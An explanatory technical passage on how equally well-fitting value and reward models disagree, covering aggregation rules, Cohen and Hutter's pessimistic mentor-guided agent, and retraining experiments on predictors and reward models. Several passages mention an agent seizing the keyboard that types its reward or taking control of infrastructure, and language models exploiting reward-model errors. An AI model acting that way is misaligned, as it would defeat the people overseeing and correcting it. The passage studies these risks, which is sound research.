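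Value models can produce the same effect. The models disagree about whether $(3,1,1)$ is better than the status quo, and likewise for $(3,1,-1)$. If the agent can take both options and their features add up, the result is $(6,2,0)$, which scores 10 for every $t$. A system that evaluates options one at a time would reject both, so its coverage depends partly on how its choices are divided into options.

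### Value functions in place of probabilities

*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. Bewley's theory describes indecisive beliefs, where an agent has one utility function and many probability distributions. An agent with indecisive tastes has one probability distribution and many utility functions, which is closer to a system with several reward models.

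When beliefs are indecisive, learning the facts ends the disagreement. In the product example, everyone agrees that winning 10 is better than losing 6, so they only need to find out whether the product succeeded. But value models can disagree even about an outcome that is certain and fully described. Better forecasts don't help then, so the system needs more human judgements or other evidence about values.

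Bewley's rule also always ranks some options, because an option that is worth more in every state has a higher expected value under every probability distribution. A set of value functions, however, may not agree that any option is better than another, as with the earlier rewards $R$ and $-R$.

Expected values of one value function under different probabilities are all in the same units, but different value functions need not share units, because multiplying one by 10 leaves its ranking of outcomes and lotteries unchanged. This rescaling doesn't affect the unanimity rule, but a rule that adds or averages scores needs some reason to treat a point from one model as equal to a point from another. For reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, the reason is that a one-point gap corresponds to a fixed choice frequency, provided that people's choices follow the formula.

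### Mean, median and worst case

Suppose only three candidate models remain, with $t = 2$, $0$ and $-10$. They give the novel option $(3,1,1)$ scores of 7, 5 and −5. Four rules for combining these scores give the following results when the option is compared with a default that all three models score at 0, and with one that they all score at −6.

| Rule | Combined score of the option | Default at 0 | Default at −6 |
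|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | none | no verdict, default stays | take the option |
| Mean | 2.3 | take the option | take the option |
| Median | 5 | take the option | take the option |
| Worst case | −5 | keep the default | take the option |

The models' scores for the novel option span 12 points in both columns. With the worse default, even the option's lowest score is 1 point above the default's. If all the models give the default the same score, the unanimity rule leaves the choice undecided only when that score lies between the option's lowest and highest scores, here −5 and 7. Whether the rule can decide therefore depends on the default as well as on how much the models disagree.

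The unanimity and worst-case rules give the same action in the first column, but they treat the status quo differently. If $(3,1,1)$ were already in place and the alternative scored 0, an agent using the unanimity rule would keep $(3,1,1)$, while one using the worst-case rule would abandon it. Bewley similarly compares his theory with Gilboa and Schmeidler's, in which people maximise the lowest expected value across the admissible probabilities. Such people rank every pair of options and would be very ready to buy insurance.

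The mean, the median and the worst case never contradict a unanimous verdict, because raising every model's score raises all three. When the models disagree, the result can depend on arbitrary features of the set of models. Multiplying the third model's scores by 10 would lower the mean from 2.3 to −12.7. If retraining produced the third model three times instead of once, the scores would be 7, 5, −5, −5 and −5, with a mean of −0.6 and a median of −5. Both rules would then reject the option without any new information about values. Duplicates don't affect unanimity or the worst case, but a single bad model can block an option under either rule.

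An agent can also vary its choice of action. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) train a system on sets of several sampled actions. Each candidate reward function scores a set by its best action, so a set does well if it contains a good action for each candidate. They prove that when the candidates are equally likely and each rewards a single, different action, the best policy picks each of those actions equally often. With four such candidates, it would choose each action a quarter of the time, while the unanimity rule could not rank the four actions against one another. This policy suits a system that offers several drafts to a user who knows what they want. It is much less suitable for a one-off, irreversible action, because each action satisfies only one of the four candidates.

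### One formula for several rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the mean, the worst case and a third common rule from a single formula. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which means training a language model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. The derivation imagines an adversary who shifts weight towards the lower scores, at a cost that grows with the distance from the original weights (measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence). A parameter $\tau$ sets the price. For $K$ equally weighted models with scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the adversary's best choice leaves the option with the score

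$$\tilde r = -\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\tau}\right)$$

When $\tau$ is very large, the penalty stops the adversary from shifting weight, and the formula gives the mean. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the worst case. The scores 7, 5 and −5 combine to 2.2 at $\tau = 100$, 0.9 at $\tau = 10$ and −3.9 at $\tau = 1$. The result crosses 0 at about $\tau = 6.3$, so the choice of $\tau$ determines whether the agent takes the novel option.

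If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula simplifies to the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$. This is the third rule, which penalises options on which the models disagree. The variance of 7, 5 and −5 is about 41, so the penalised score is 0.3 at $\tau = 10$ and −18.3 at $\tau = 1$. The second score is far below −5, the lowest any model gave, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* notes that no weighting of the models could produce such a score.

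A variance penalty can reject an option that every model prefers. Suppose three models score one option at 1, 1 and 1 and another at 2, 2 and 11. Every model scores the second option higher, but at $\tau = 1$ its penalised score is −8.5, compared with 1 for the first. The paper still recommends the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a few models give little information about the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models.

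The same paper also derives an optimistic version, in which uncertainty raises the score, by treating an action's reward as evidence that the action is optimal and averaging over the possible rewards. At $\tau = 10$, the novel option then scores 3.5 instead of 0.9. The argument for the pessimistic version is practical rather than mathematical, because a language model trained against a reward model tends to find and exploit that model's mistakes. Both versions give every option a number, so they can rank any two options, which the unanimity rule cannot always do. A later section covers the evidence on how well these rules perform with trained reward models.

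### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine worst-case reasoning with a default of handing the decision to someone else. Their agent is an idealised learner with a large collection of world models. Each predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive, so two models can disagree about facts, values or both.

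At every step, the agent updates the probability of each world model from its experience. It then takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level $\beta$, such as 95%. It looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. Before acting, it also randomly draws one world model and one model of a mentor, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate the mentor's expected reward. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case expected reward by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case reward is 0, the mentor chooses the action.

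The main theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event $E$, consider a model $\mu_E$ that matches the true world until $E$ occurs and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. No experience without $E$ can distinguish $\mu_E$ from the truth, just as no comparison in the three-feature example could determine $t$. As long as $\mu_E$ is among the models the agent considers, any plan that brings about $E$ immediately has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that

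$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to $\mu_E$. The guarantee covers disasters that the designers can't describe, because it applies to every event simple enough for one of the agent's models to detect. Underspecification is what makes the theorem work: the agent avoids $E$ because its data leave open a model in which $E$ is terrible.

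This protection requires extreme caution when the initial probability is small. If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a million, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor makes the decisions, which would raise the probability of the true model and so allow a smaller $\beta$. The theorem also applies to good events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably never be the first to cure a disease unless the mentor took the decisive step.

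Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent still performs at least as well as the mentor in the long run, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero. It can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 1/2. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half of the time, because that action is familiar and there is strong evidence that it earns more.

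These results have major limitations. Computing the agent's policy is intractable except for very simple collections of models. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level. The collection must also contain the true world model, as the guarantees for the safe set require too.

Cohen and Hutter also informally discuss models that disagree only about what counts as reward. Suppose human operators rate an agent and type its reward into a keyboard. The agent's experience fits both a model in which reward is whatever number someone types and a model in which reward is the operators' satisfaction. The two models conflict only over novel actions, such as seizing the keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might gain by seizing it to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considered both models would judge the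 action by the second and presumably avoid it. Cohen and Hutter regard this as motivation for their approach and don't claim to have proved it.

### Do the stakes rise with novelty?

The claim that the unanimity rule is inert where decisions matter most needs a further premise: that important decisions tend to be novel ones.

Optimisation gives one reason to believe this. Suppose an agent may choose any option $(3,1,k)$ with $k$ between 0 and 10, and uses only the model with $t = 2$. It picks $k = 10$, the option least like the training data, for a score of 25. The model with $t = -10$ scores the same option at −95. The two models' scores differ by $12k$, so searching for a high score leads the agent to the options where a mistake about $t$ would do the most harm. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, the same thing can happen in real training, where optimising against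 a reward model can push a language model towards unfamiliar outputs that score highly without being any better.

Another reason is that more powerful systems face less familiar choices, with larger consequences. A system that can only answer questions mostly meets situations like those its labellers saw, but one that could run a power grid or redesign an institution would face choices that no one has compared before and that affect many people. In the keyboard example, Cohen and Hutter note that keeping permanent control of the reward could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure, which would be unprecedented and disastrous.

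Many high-stakes decisions are familiar. Hospitals treat heart attacks every day, and the painkiller question that motivated Khani and colleagues is both common and dangerous to get wrong. Many novel decisions are trivial, such as how to rhyme the name of a newly discovered beetle. Cohen and Hutter point out that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice. Almost every case is therefore new in some respect, but the new part usually makes no difference.

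We could test the premise for a particular system by weighting each decision by its stakes when we calculate coverage. Suppose a system faces 900 familiar decisions and 100 novel ones, and the unanimity rule gives verdicts on all the familiar decisions and none of the novel ones. The rule's unweighted coverage is 90%, but if each novel decision matters fifty times as much as a familiar one, its weighted coverage is only about 15%.

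The source of the high stakes also matters. When an option has large effects that the training data never tested, the models' scores spread out and unanimity becomes less likely. When doing nothing is dangerous, the default scores badly and more options beat it under every model, as in the column with a default of −6. A familiar emergency can therefore be an easy case for the rule. In a novel emergency, the models may also disagree about how bad the default is, and then the rule may again give no verdict.

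### Is giving no verdict a fault or a safeguard?

Critics of the rule can object that a system isn't necessarily safe just because it reaches no verdict. Suppose the models score the default at −6, −6 and 0, and the novel option at 7, 5 and −5 as before. The third model scores the default higher, so the rule keeps it. Compared with the novel option, the default is 13 or 11 points worse if the first or second model is right, and 5 points better if the third is right. Whoever sets the default effectively decides all such cases, and may have chosen it with ordinary situations in mind. Bewley's uninsured worker shows that a default can lead to such a loss even when it looks harmless.

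Bewley defends inertia modestly, saying that it may seem conservative and boring but simplifies life by making changes of plan less frequent. A stronger reply is that the lack of a verdict can prompt the system to ask someone. "Knows What It Knows" learners and Cohen and Hutter's agent both do this, and the answers improve their later decisions. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* also mentions a method by Xu and colleagues (2026) that sends cases on which a reward model is uncertain to a stronger language model. On this view, an early "no verdict" is useful information that a rule that always returned a number would hide.

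This reply depends on what the person or stronger model can do. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who monitors an agent may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if we could trust the mentor never to take those actions by accident. They therefore have the mentor choose the action instead of approving the agent's proposal. This avoids having to judge a plan too complex to understand, but it limits the agent to new things that the mentor would try.

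The original example, with the default at 0, shows when asking is worthwhile. If the three models are equally likely, keeping the default earns 0 and following the mean earns 2.3 on average. Asking someone who always knows the right answer earns 7, 5 or 0, an average of 4, so asking is better than following the mean as long as the delay loses less than about 1.7 points. If asking loses no points but the person is sometimes wrong, asking is better only while their error rate is below about 29%.

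## Experiments on predictors whose answers can be checked

Theory shows that well-fitting models can disagree, but measuring how often they do takes experiments. Predictors of facts are a good place to start because someone can check their answers, such as whether a released prisoner will return to prison or which object a photograph shows. Researchers have studied these predictors in two ways. Some search for as many well-fitting models as possible and count the conflicts among them, almost always on familiar cases. Others retrain the same model many times with new random seeds and compare the copies on a stress test, a set of inputs chosen to check something the ordinary test doesn't.

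### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues measure conflict with two numbers. Both compare a baseline model, such as the most accurate one, with its competitors, the other models in the Rashomon set. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one competitor conflicts with the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single competitor conflicts with it. For $n$ cases and a baseline $h_0$,

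$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)] \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

Suppose four models each predict yes or no for ten people, and each is wrong about two of them.

| Model | Wrong about persons | Conflicts with A on persons |
|---|---|---|
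| A (baseline) | 1, 2 | |
| B | 1, 3 | 2, 3 |
| C | 4, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| D | 2, 6 | 1, 6 |

Replacing A with C would change four predictions, more than replacing it with B or D, so the discrepancy is 40%. For six of the ten people, at least one competitor makes a different prediction from A, so the ambiguity is 60%. The unanimity rule would give a verdict only on persons 7 to 10. Its coverage always equals 100% minus the ambiguity.

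In the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found a discrepancy of over 17% and an ambiguity of 44% among models within 1% of the best accuracy. A system that required all of these models to agree would give no verdict on 44% of the people in its training data. They used integer programming, which can find the most conflicting linear classifier exactly, so their figures include classifiers that ordinary training might never return.

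*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) applies both measures, ambiguity and discrepancy, to risk scores in medicine, lending and criminal justice. Discrepancy was highest on a dataset about rearrests, while ambiguity was highest on one about sleep apnoea. Both also depended on whether a good model was defined as one with nearly the lowest loss or one with nearly the highest AUC, which measures how reliably a model scores a positive case above a negative one.

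In the same paper, the ambiguity for predictions of rearrest was 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. An overall figure can therefore hide a group in which nearly everyone's prediction depends on the choice of model. A small group adds little to the average error, so models can differ widely in their predictions for its members and all stay within the tolerance.

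### Recidivism in Catalonia

Catalan prisons have used a risk assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Singh and Castillo searched for alternatives that score prisoners by adding whole-number points for 43 features. With a tolerance of 1%, the search produced 78 models, which they tested on 1,881 people released in 2019.

Two of these models, picked at random, gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people, so the prediction for about 30% depended on the model chosen. That 30% share, called ambiguity, can rise but not fall as more models join the set, while the average disagreement between pairs, here 9%, may not change much. A reader comparing studies therefore has to check which of the two measures each one reports.

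The models agreed much more than their error rates required. Singh and Castillo prove a lower limit on average agreement that depends only on the number of models and their average error. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of the time, roughly the error of the best-fitting models on this test, the limit is 54%. Most of the conflicts involved people whose scores were close to the threshold. The points assigned to a feature varied widely across models, but the models tended to be wrong about the same people.

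Other datasets may produce more conflict. Singh and Castillo kept only models whose scores rise with every adverse feature and whose error rates are similar across groups, and they think these requirements may explain part of the agreement. Their 78 models are only a sample of the Rashomon set, so ambiguity across the full set could be well above 30%. The difference between 30% and the 44% for COMPAS is therefore weak evidence about which population is harder to predict.

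To settle the conflicts, they recommend giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns. For yes-or-no predictions, this policy predicts reoffending only when all the models do, which is the unanimity rule with "will not reoffend" as the default. A typical single model wrongly flagged 43% of the people who did not reoffend and missed 17% of those who did. The lowest-score policy wrongly flagged 28% and missed 31%.

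About 29% of the people in the test reoffended. Given those rates, the 78 models must have unanimously predicted reoffending for roughly 750 people, only about half of whom reoffended. A typical single model had a precision of about 44%. Requiring all 78 models to agree raised precision by only a few points because their errors overlapped so much.

Singh and Castillo give two reasons why the lowest-score policy still did better than combining the models' predictions or picking a model at random. First, most people don't reoffend, so a low score is usually right in a doubtful case. Second, the training data was skewed. Nobody counts as a non-recidivist until five years after release, so the data for 2015 to 2018 included people who had already reoffended but nobody who hadn't. This imbalance can make every model overestimate risk, and taking the lowest score offsets some of that.

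### Choosing people when places are scarce

Many decisions select a few people from a large group, and equally good models can repeatedly pass over the same people. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a hospital with 1,000 patients and 250 places in a care programme. In one version, about 320 patients qualified because they would have at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year. The hospital didn't know who they were, so it used a model to predict need and admitted the 250 patients who scored highest.

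Jain and colleagues used each of four methods to sample around a thousand or more well-fitting models. A typical selection included about 219 qualified patients and 31 others. Any other selection with the same numbers of each would have been equally successful. If the hospital had drawn one of these selections at random, each qualified patient would have had a 68% chance of a place. But 15% to 30% of the qualified patients, depending on the sampling method, got no place under any of the sampled models. Each selection left out about 32% of the qualified patients, so the models largely left out the same patients.

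The hospital could not have identified most of those equally successful selections beforehand without knowing who would fall ill, so their existence doesn't prove that a better predictor was available. It does show that unanimity among models can be misleading. All the models used much the same information about the patients, and they all rejected people whose illness could not be predicted from it.

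The sampling method also greatly affected how varied the models were, so a designer who wants diverse candidates can't judge their diversity by counting them. Jain and colleagues trained 997 networks on resampled data and obtained 997 different selections of patients. They obtained only 75 from 959 snapshots of networks whose training data they kept reshuffling, and 54 from 999 networks with slightly altered weights.

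*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes three methods for removing conflicts between good models. The first corrects outliers, which are cases whose recorded label none of the good models can predict, because an outlier can make the models' predictions vary in the region around it. The second uses validation data to find and fix each model's biases near a given test case. The third finds pairs of models that disagree around the test case and adjusts their conflicting predictions. Across several datasets, these methods reduced disagreement while keeping accuracy competitive. However, fixing local biases requires labelled cases close to the test case, and a novel case has none.

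### New seeds on familiar data

Models with about the same accuracy can disagree even when researchers don't look for unusual ones. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained networks that differed only in their random seed, 500 on each of five tabular datasets and 200 on each of two image datasets. The networks for each dataset were about equally accurate. On Taiwanese credit defaults, for example, their accuracy was 82.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but at least two of the networks they compared gave different answers on 8.2% of the test cases.

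This share was between 3.7% and 9.8% in six of the seven datasets, and 57% in a German credit dataset with only 800 examples. Removing a single training example while keeping the seed fixed also caused conflicts, on 3% to 6% of cases in the six datasets and 26% in the German one.

In these results, models with equal average accuracy disagree on a noticeable share of familiar cases, and on more than half of them when training data are scarce. This undermines the claim that candidate models disagree only on novel cases. Anyone who measures disagreement on novel cases needs the rate on familiar cases for comparison.

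Networks that agree can all be wrong. One dataset concerned doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Each network was wrong on about 31% of the test cases, but the networks conflicted on only 9.8%. Even if a network was wrong on every contested case, it must have made the rest of its mistakes on cases where all the networks agreed. The networks were therefore unanimous and wrong on at least 21% of all cases, which is almost a quarter of the cases where they agreed.

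Black and colleagues propose a rule that is less strict than unanimity. It gives the most common answer if a statistical test finds that the lead over the runner-up is unlikely to be chance, and otherwise abstains. When the votes go to only two answers, at least nine of ten networks must agree at the usual 5% level, or 15 of 20. With five networks, the rule always abstains, because five random votes between two answers would all match 6.25% of the time. With 20 networks, it abstained on 1.4% to 3.6% of cases in six datasets and on 16.5% in the German dataset. When two separate groups of networks both gave an answer, they never contradicted each other in the tests.

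Adding models makes this rule abstain less often, whereas it can only make the unanimity rule abstain more often. The first rule estimates what most retrained networks would answer, but Black and colleagues point out that this answer may be wrong. On the warfarin data, abstaining raised accuracy on the answered cases only from 68.8% to 69.1%. On the German data, it raised accuracy from about 75% to about 80%.

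### New seeds on stress tests

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues used the same kind of retraining to check whether copies that do equally well on the ordinary test also do equally well elsewhere. In one experiment, the network detected diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. They made ten copies that differed only in the random starting weights for the last stage of training. The ordinary test had 3,712 images, and the stress test had 287 images from a type of camera not used for the training images.

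The copies' AUC varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test. The new camera's set of images was smaller, which makes measurements noisier, so D'Amour and colleagues checked whether the difference in size could explain the extra variation. If the two spreads were equal, a gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time. They also compared how well two copies' predicted risks matched the actual frequency of disease. The copies performed almost identically on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly differently on the new one, so testing them on the familiar cameras would have given a doctor no reason to prefer either.

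The language experiment used BERT, a model with 340 million parameters that was widely used at the time. BERT was trained from scratch five times, and each of the five versions was then trained 20 separate times to decide which person or thing a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting copies scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test.

The stress test used sentences that mention someone's profession and contain "he" or "she". The wording of each sentence settles whom the pronoun refers to, so a model can answer correctly without stereotypes about who does which job. D'Amour and colleagues measured how closely each copy's answers followed the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the copies. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of models, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much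 as changing the type of model.

Accuracy on the ordinary test was almost uncorrelated with how much a copy relied on stereotypes (the rank correlation was 0.08, with a confidence interval that includes zero). The copies came from five initial versions, and those from the same version tended to behave alike. A designer who varies only the last stage of training therefore samples a narrower range of candidates than one who trains each candidate from scratch.

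D'Amour and colleagues think their experiments underestimate underspecification, because they mostly varied only the seed. Developers make many other choices that leave ordinary accuracy unchanged, such as the learning rate or how they represent the data. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish arbitrary choices, such as the seed, from conventional ones, such as adopting a popular type of model without checking whether it suits the task. Conventional choices make different developers' models more alike, so even models from several companies may share a mistake.

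A thorough search for conflicting models can overstate the disagreement a designer would see in practice, while retraining with new seeds can understate it.

### Larger models

The BERT experiment is six years old, and newer experiments on many seeds of one language model have not been much larger. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of language models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. It compared the runs' performance on various tasks, internal representations and course of training, and concluded that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

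Two of the exceptions were runs of the largest model, with seeds 3 and 4. Their training loss had suddenly jumped, and they performed worse than the other runs. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they assign to text. By this measure, the two runs were much further from the other runs than those were from each other. Because of their worse performance, they would fall outside a Rashomon set with a small tolerance, so their divergence isn't evidence that equally good models disagree.

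Stable performance on average doesn't contradict the earlier results, because D'Amour and colleagues' copies were also stable on their ordinary tests. The largest PolyPythias models have 410 million parameters, slightly more than BERT's 340 million, while the typical reward model described earlier had 72 billion. Retraining a large model is expensive, and even with the small PolyPythias models, *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) used only five of the ten seeds to save computing.

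In image experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, copies of a larger model disagreed with each other less often. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and 30 copies of BiT, a much larger network that had first been trained on about 300 million images. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16.0% of the ImageNet test photographs, compared with 6.4% for two copies of BiT. Size may not be the only reason, since all the BiT copies started from the same pretrained network, while the ResNet-50 copies started from scratch.

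Underspecification remained in the larger network, BiT. When D'Amour and colleagues sharply distorted the contrast of the photographs, the accuracy of the BiT copies had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 points on the ordinary test.

### Agreement away from the training data

ObjectNet is a stress test made of photographs that show familiar kinds of objects in unusual settings. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 50.9% of these photographs, compared with 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the ImageNet classes that appear in ObjectNet. For BiT, the rates were 25.3% and 9.4%. Disagreement was more than twice as high on ObjectNet for both networks.

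The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies on ObjectNet had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, although any two copies disagreed on about half of the photographs. A researcher who compares only the average scores of retrained models can miss most of the disagreement between them.

The published figures also set an upper limit on how often two copies are right when they agree. The two copies can't both be right more often than either one is, so the share of their common answers that are right is at most their average accuracy divided by the rate at which they agree.

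| Network and test | Average accuracy | Two copies agree | Common answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.9% | 84.0% | at most 90% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 25.9% | 49.1% | at most 53% |
| BiT, ImageNet | 86.2% | 93.6% | at most 92% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 52.0% | 74.7% | at most 70% |

A rule that answered only when two copies agreed would lose coverage and precision on the unfamiliar photographs. With ResNet-50, it would still answer about half the time, and at least 47% of those answers would be wrong. Requiring all 50 copies to agree would reduce coverage further and might improve precision, but we can't tell by how much from the pairwise figures.

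Disagreement also rose roughly in proportion to error. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed about two-thirds as often as a single copy was wrong, on both ImageNet and ObjectNet. For BiT, the ratio was about half on both tests. So in these experiments, frequent disagreement was a reasonable sign that a set of images was difficult, though it did not identify every image the copies got wrong.

Models can lose accuracy on unfamiliar data without disagreeing much. The people in Singh and Castillo's test left prison later than nearly everyone in the training data. The accuracy of the best-fitting models fell from 76% on the training data to 65% on the test, but the 78 models still agreed with one another 91% of the time because they largely shared the mistake that the change exposed.

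Models can also become unreliable on different cases. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. They then altered the test records by shifting the recorded time of day and removing blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Two networks that differed only in their random seed both changed many of their decisions in response, but mostly about different patients or at different times.

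The networks had learned to rely on hospital routines, since staff take blood from most patients in the morning and from the more worrying ones at other hours as well. This reliance was unnecessary, because a network trained without the recorded times predicted equally well on ordinary records. When a procedure is underspecified, developers may be able to rule out unwanted models without losing accuracy on ordinary data, if they know which feature the models should ignore.

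Predictors can therefore either disagree or make the same error on a new kind of input, and the input's distance from the training data isn't enough to determine which.

Performance on one kind of unfamiliar input is also a poor guide to performance on another. D'Amour and colleagues tested another 100 copies of BERT that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their accuracy on one standard test lay between 83.4% and 84.4%, but it varied far more on most stress tests. A copy that ranked high on sentences with spelling mistakes, for example, did not reliably rank high on problems with numbers, so picking the copy that does best on one stress test does not guarantee good performance on other unfamiliar inputs.

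### What carries over to value models

Researchers can retrain value models in the same way and count their disagreements without knowing the correct answers. They can also use what D'Amour and colleagues call contrastive tests, which change one detail of an input and check whether the output changes in an unexpected way. For a reward model, they could add a sentence of padding to a response and measure how much the score from each retrained model rises. The tester only has to judge that padding should not improve a response, which is easier than judging how good the response is.

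Disagreement is harder to interpret for pairwise comparisons than for photographs. Two image classifiers that are both wrong can name different objects, so they may disagree more as they get worse. But when two value models both choose the worse of two responses, they agree. If two models have the same accuracy $p$ and make errors independently, they disagree on a share $2p(1-p)$ of pairs, which is 18% when both are 90% accurate and 42% when both are 70% accurate or both are 30% accurate. The disagreement rate alone therefore can't distinguish models that usually choose correctly from models that usually choose wrongly.

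Researchers can check the accuracy of models that predict facts. They needed records of who returned to prison to find that about half of the people whom all 78 Catalan models flagged did not reoffend. Haghighat and colleagues likewise need labelled cases to tell which models are biased and in what direction. Such records may never exist for a novel question of value.

The choice of a default also depended on more than the data. Singh and Castillo justify giving prisoners the lowest score by the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Using later records, they found that this default nearly doubled the share of reoffenders whom the models missed. Designers can't check a default for conflicting value models in this way unless people eventually agree on which decisions were mistakes.

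## Experiments that retrain reward models on the same preferences

Reward models give the most direct evidence on whether equally good value models disagree about novel cases, because researchers can train many of them on the same human judgements and compare their rankings. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind at Google, reported in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). D'Amour and Heller were on the team, and the design extends their retraining experiments from 2020.

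### Twenty-five reward models per task and size

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, all on the same collection of web text. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and determined which part of the text each copy saw, since no copy got through the whole collection. The team then fine-tuned each copy five times per task with different seeds, which made 25 reward models for every task and size.

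Two of the three tasks used human comparisons. In TL;DR, people compared summaries of Reddit posts. In Helpfulness, they compared an assistant's replies, and the reward models were trained on about 22,000 of these comparisons. For the third task, the models learned from labelled single examples to judge whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of held-out accuracy across each set of 25 models.

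| Parameters | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 66.7 ± 0.7% | 86.7 ± 0.9% |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 68.5 ± 0.4% | 88.3 ± 1.2% |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 69.2 ± 0.6% | 91.3 ± 0.5% |

The models in each set therefore fit the human judgements about equally well, as the first of the three propositions requires. However, two models with 69.3% accuracy could still conflict on up to 61% of the held-out pairs, according to the limit that Marx and colleagues proved. Eisenstein and colleagues report how much accuracy varies on those pairs but not how often the models conflict, so there is no baseline from those pairs to compare with the conflicts on new outputs.

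### Choosing among new outputs

Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-$n$ selection to compare the models on new outputs. A language model writes $n$ outputs for a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table shows how often two reward models with 770 million parameters picked the same output.

| Outputs to choose from | TL;DR, different pretraining seeds | TL;DR, same pretraining seed | Helpfulness, different pretraining seeds | Helpfulness, same pretraining seed |
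|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 89% | 81% | 87% |
| 4 | 62% | 79% | 66% | 77% |
| 16 | 39% | 65% | 41% | 58% |
| 32 | 32% | 59% | 32% | 51% |

When choosing among 16 outputs, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different ones 55% to 61% of the time across both tasks and all three sizes. Two models with the same pretraining seed did so 31% to 45% of the time. Varying only the fine-tuning seed therefore produces a narrower range of models, as D'Amour and colleagues had found with BERT.

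Agreement falls down each column because a longer list contains more outputs that are nearly as good as the best. All the outputs come from the same language model, so the decline isn't evidence that the reward models disagree more on stranger outputs. The row with two outputs is easier to interpret because it is an ordinary pairwise comparison. On TL;DR, reward models from different pretraining seeds conflicted on 22% of these pairs, and reward models from the same seed conflicted on 11%.

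Eisenstein and colleagues also report how reward models score each other's top picks. When a reward model chose between two summaries, its pick was 0.58 points above the average summary on its own scores and 0.44 points above average, or 76% as much, on the scores of models from other pretraining seeds. With 64 summaries, the gains were 2.12 and 1.56 points, or 74%. So even when two models would pick different summaries, each usually scores the other's choice well above average, and the share of the gain that carries over hardly changes with more summaries to choose from.

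The same figures indicate how close the conflicts are to ties. When a model picks the better of two summaries, the gain is 24% smaller as scored by the other models than as scored by the model that picked. This implies that the pairs in conflict account for 12% of the total score gap, although they make up 22% of the pairs. Their gaps are therefore about half as large, on average, as the gaps on pairs where the models agree. Among models from the same pretraining seed, they are only about a quarter as large. Changing the pretraining seed thus makes conflicts both more frequent and further from ties.

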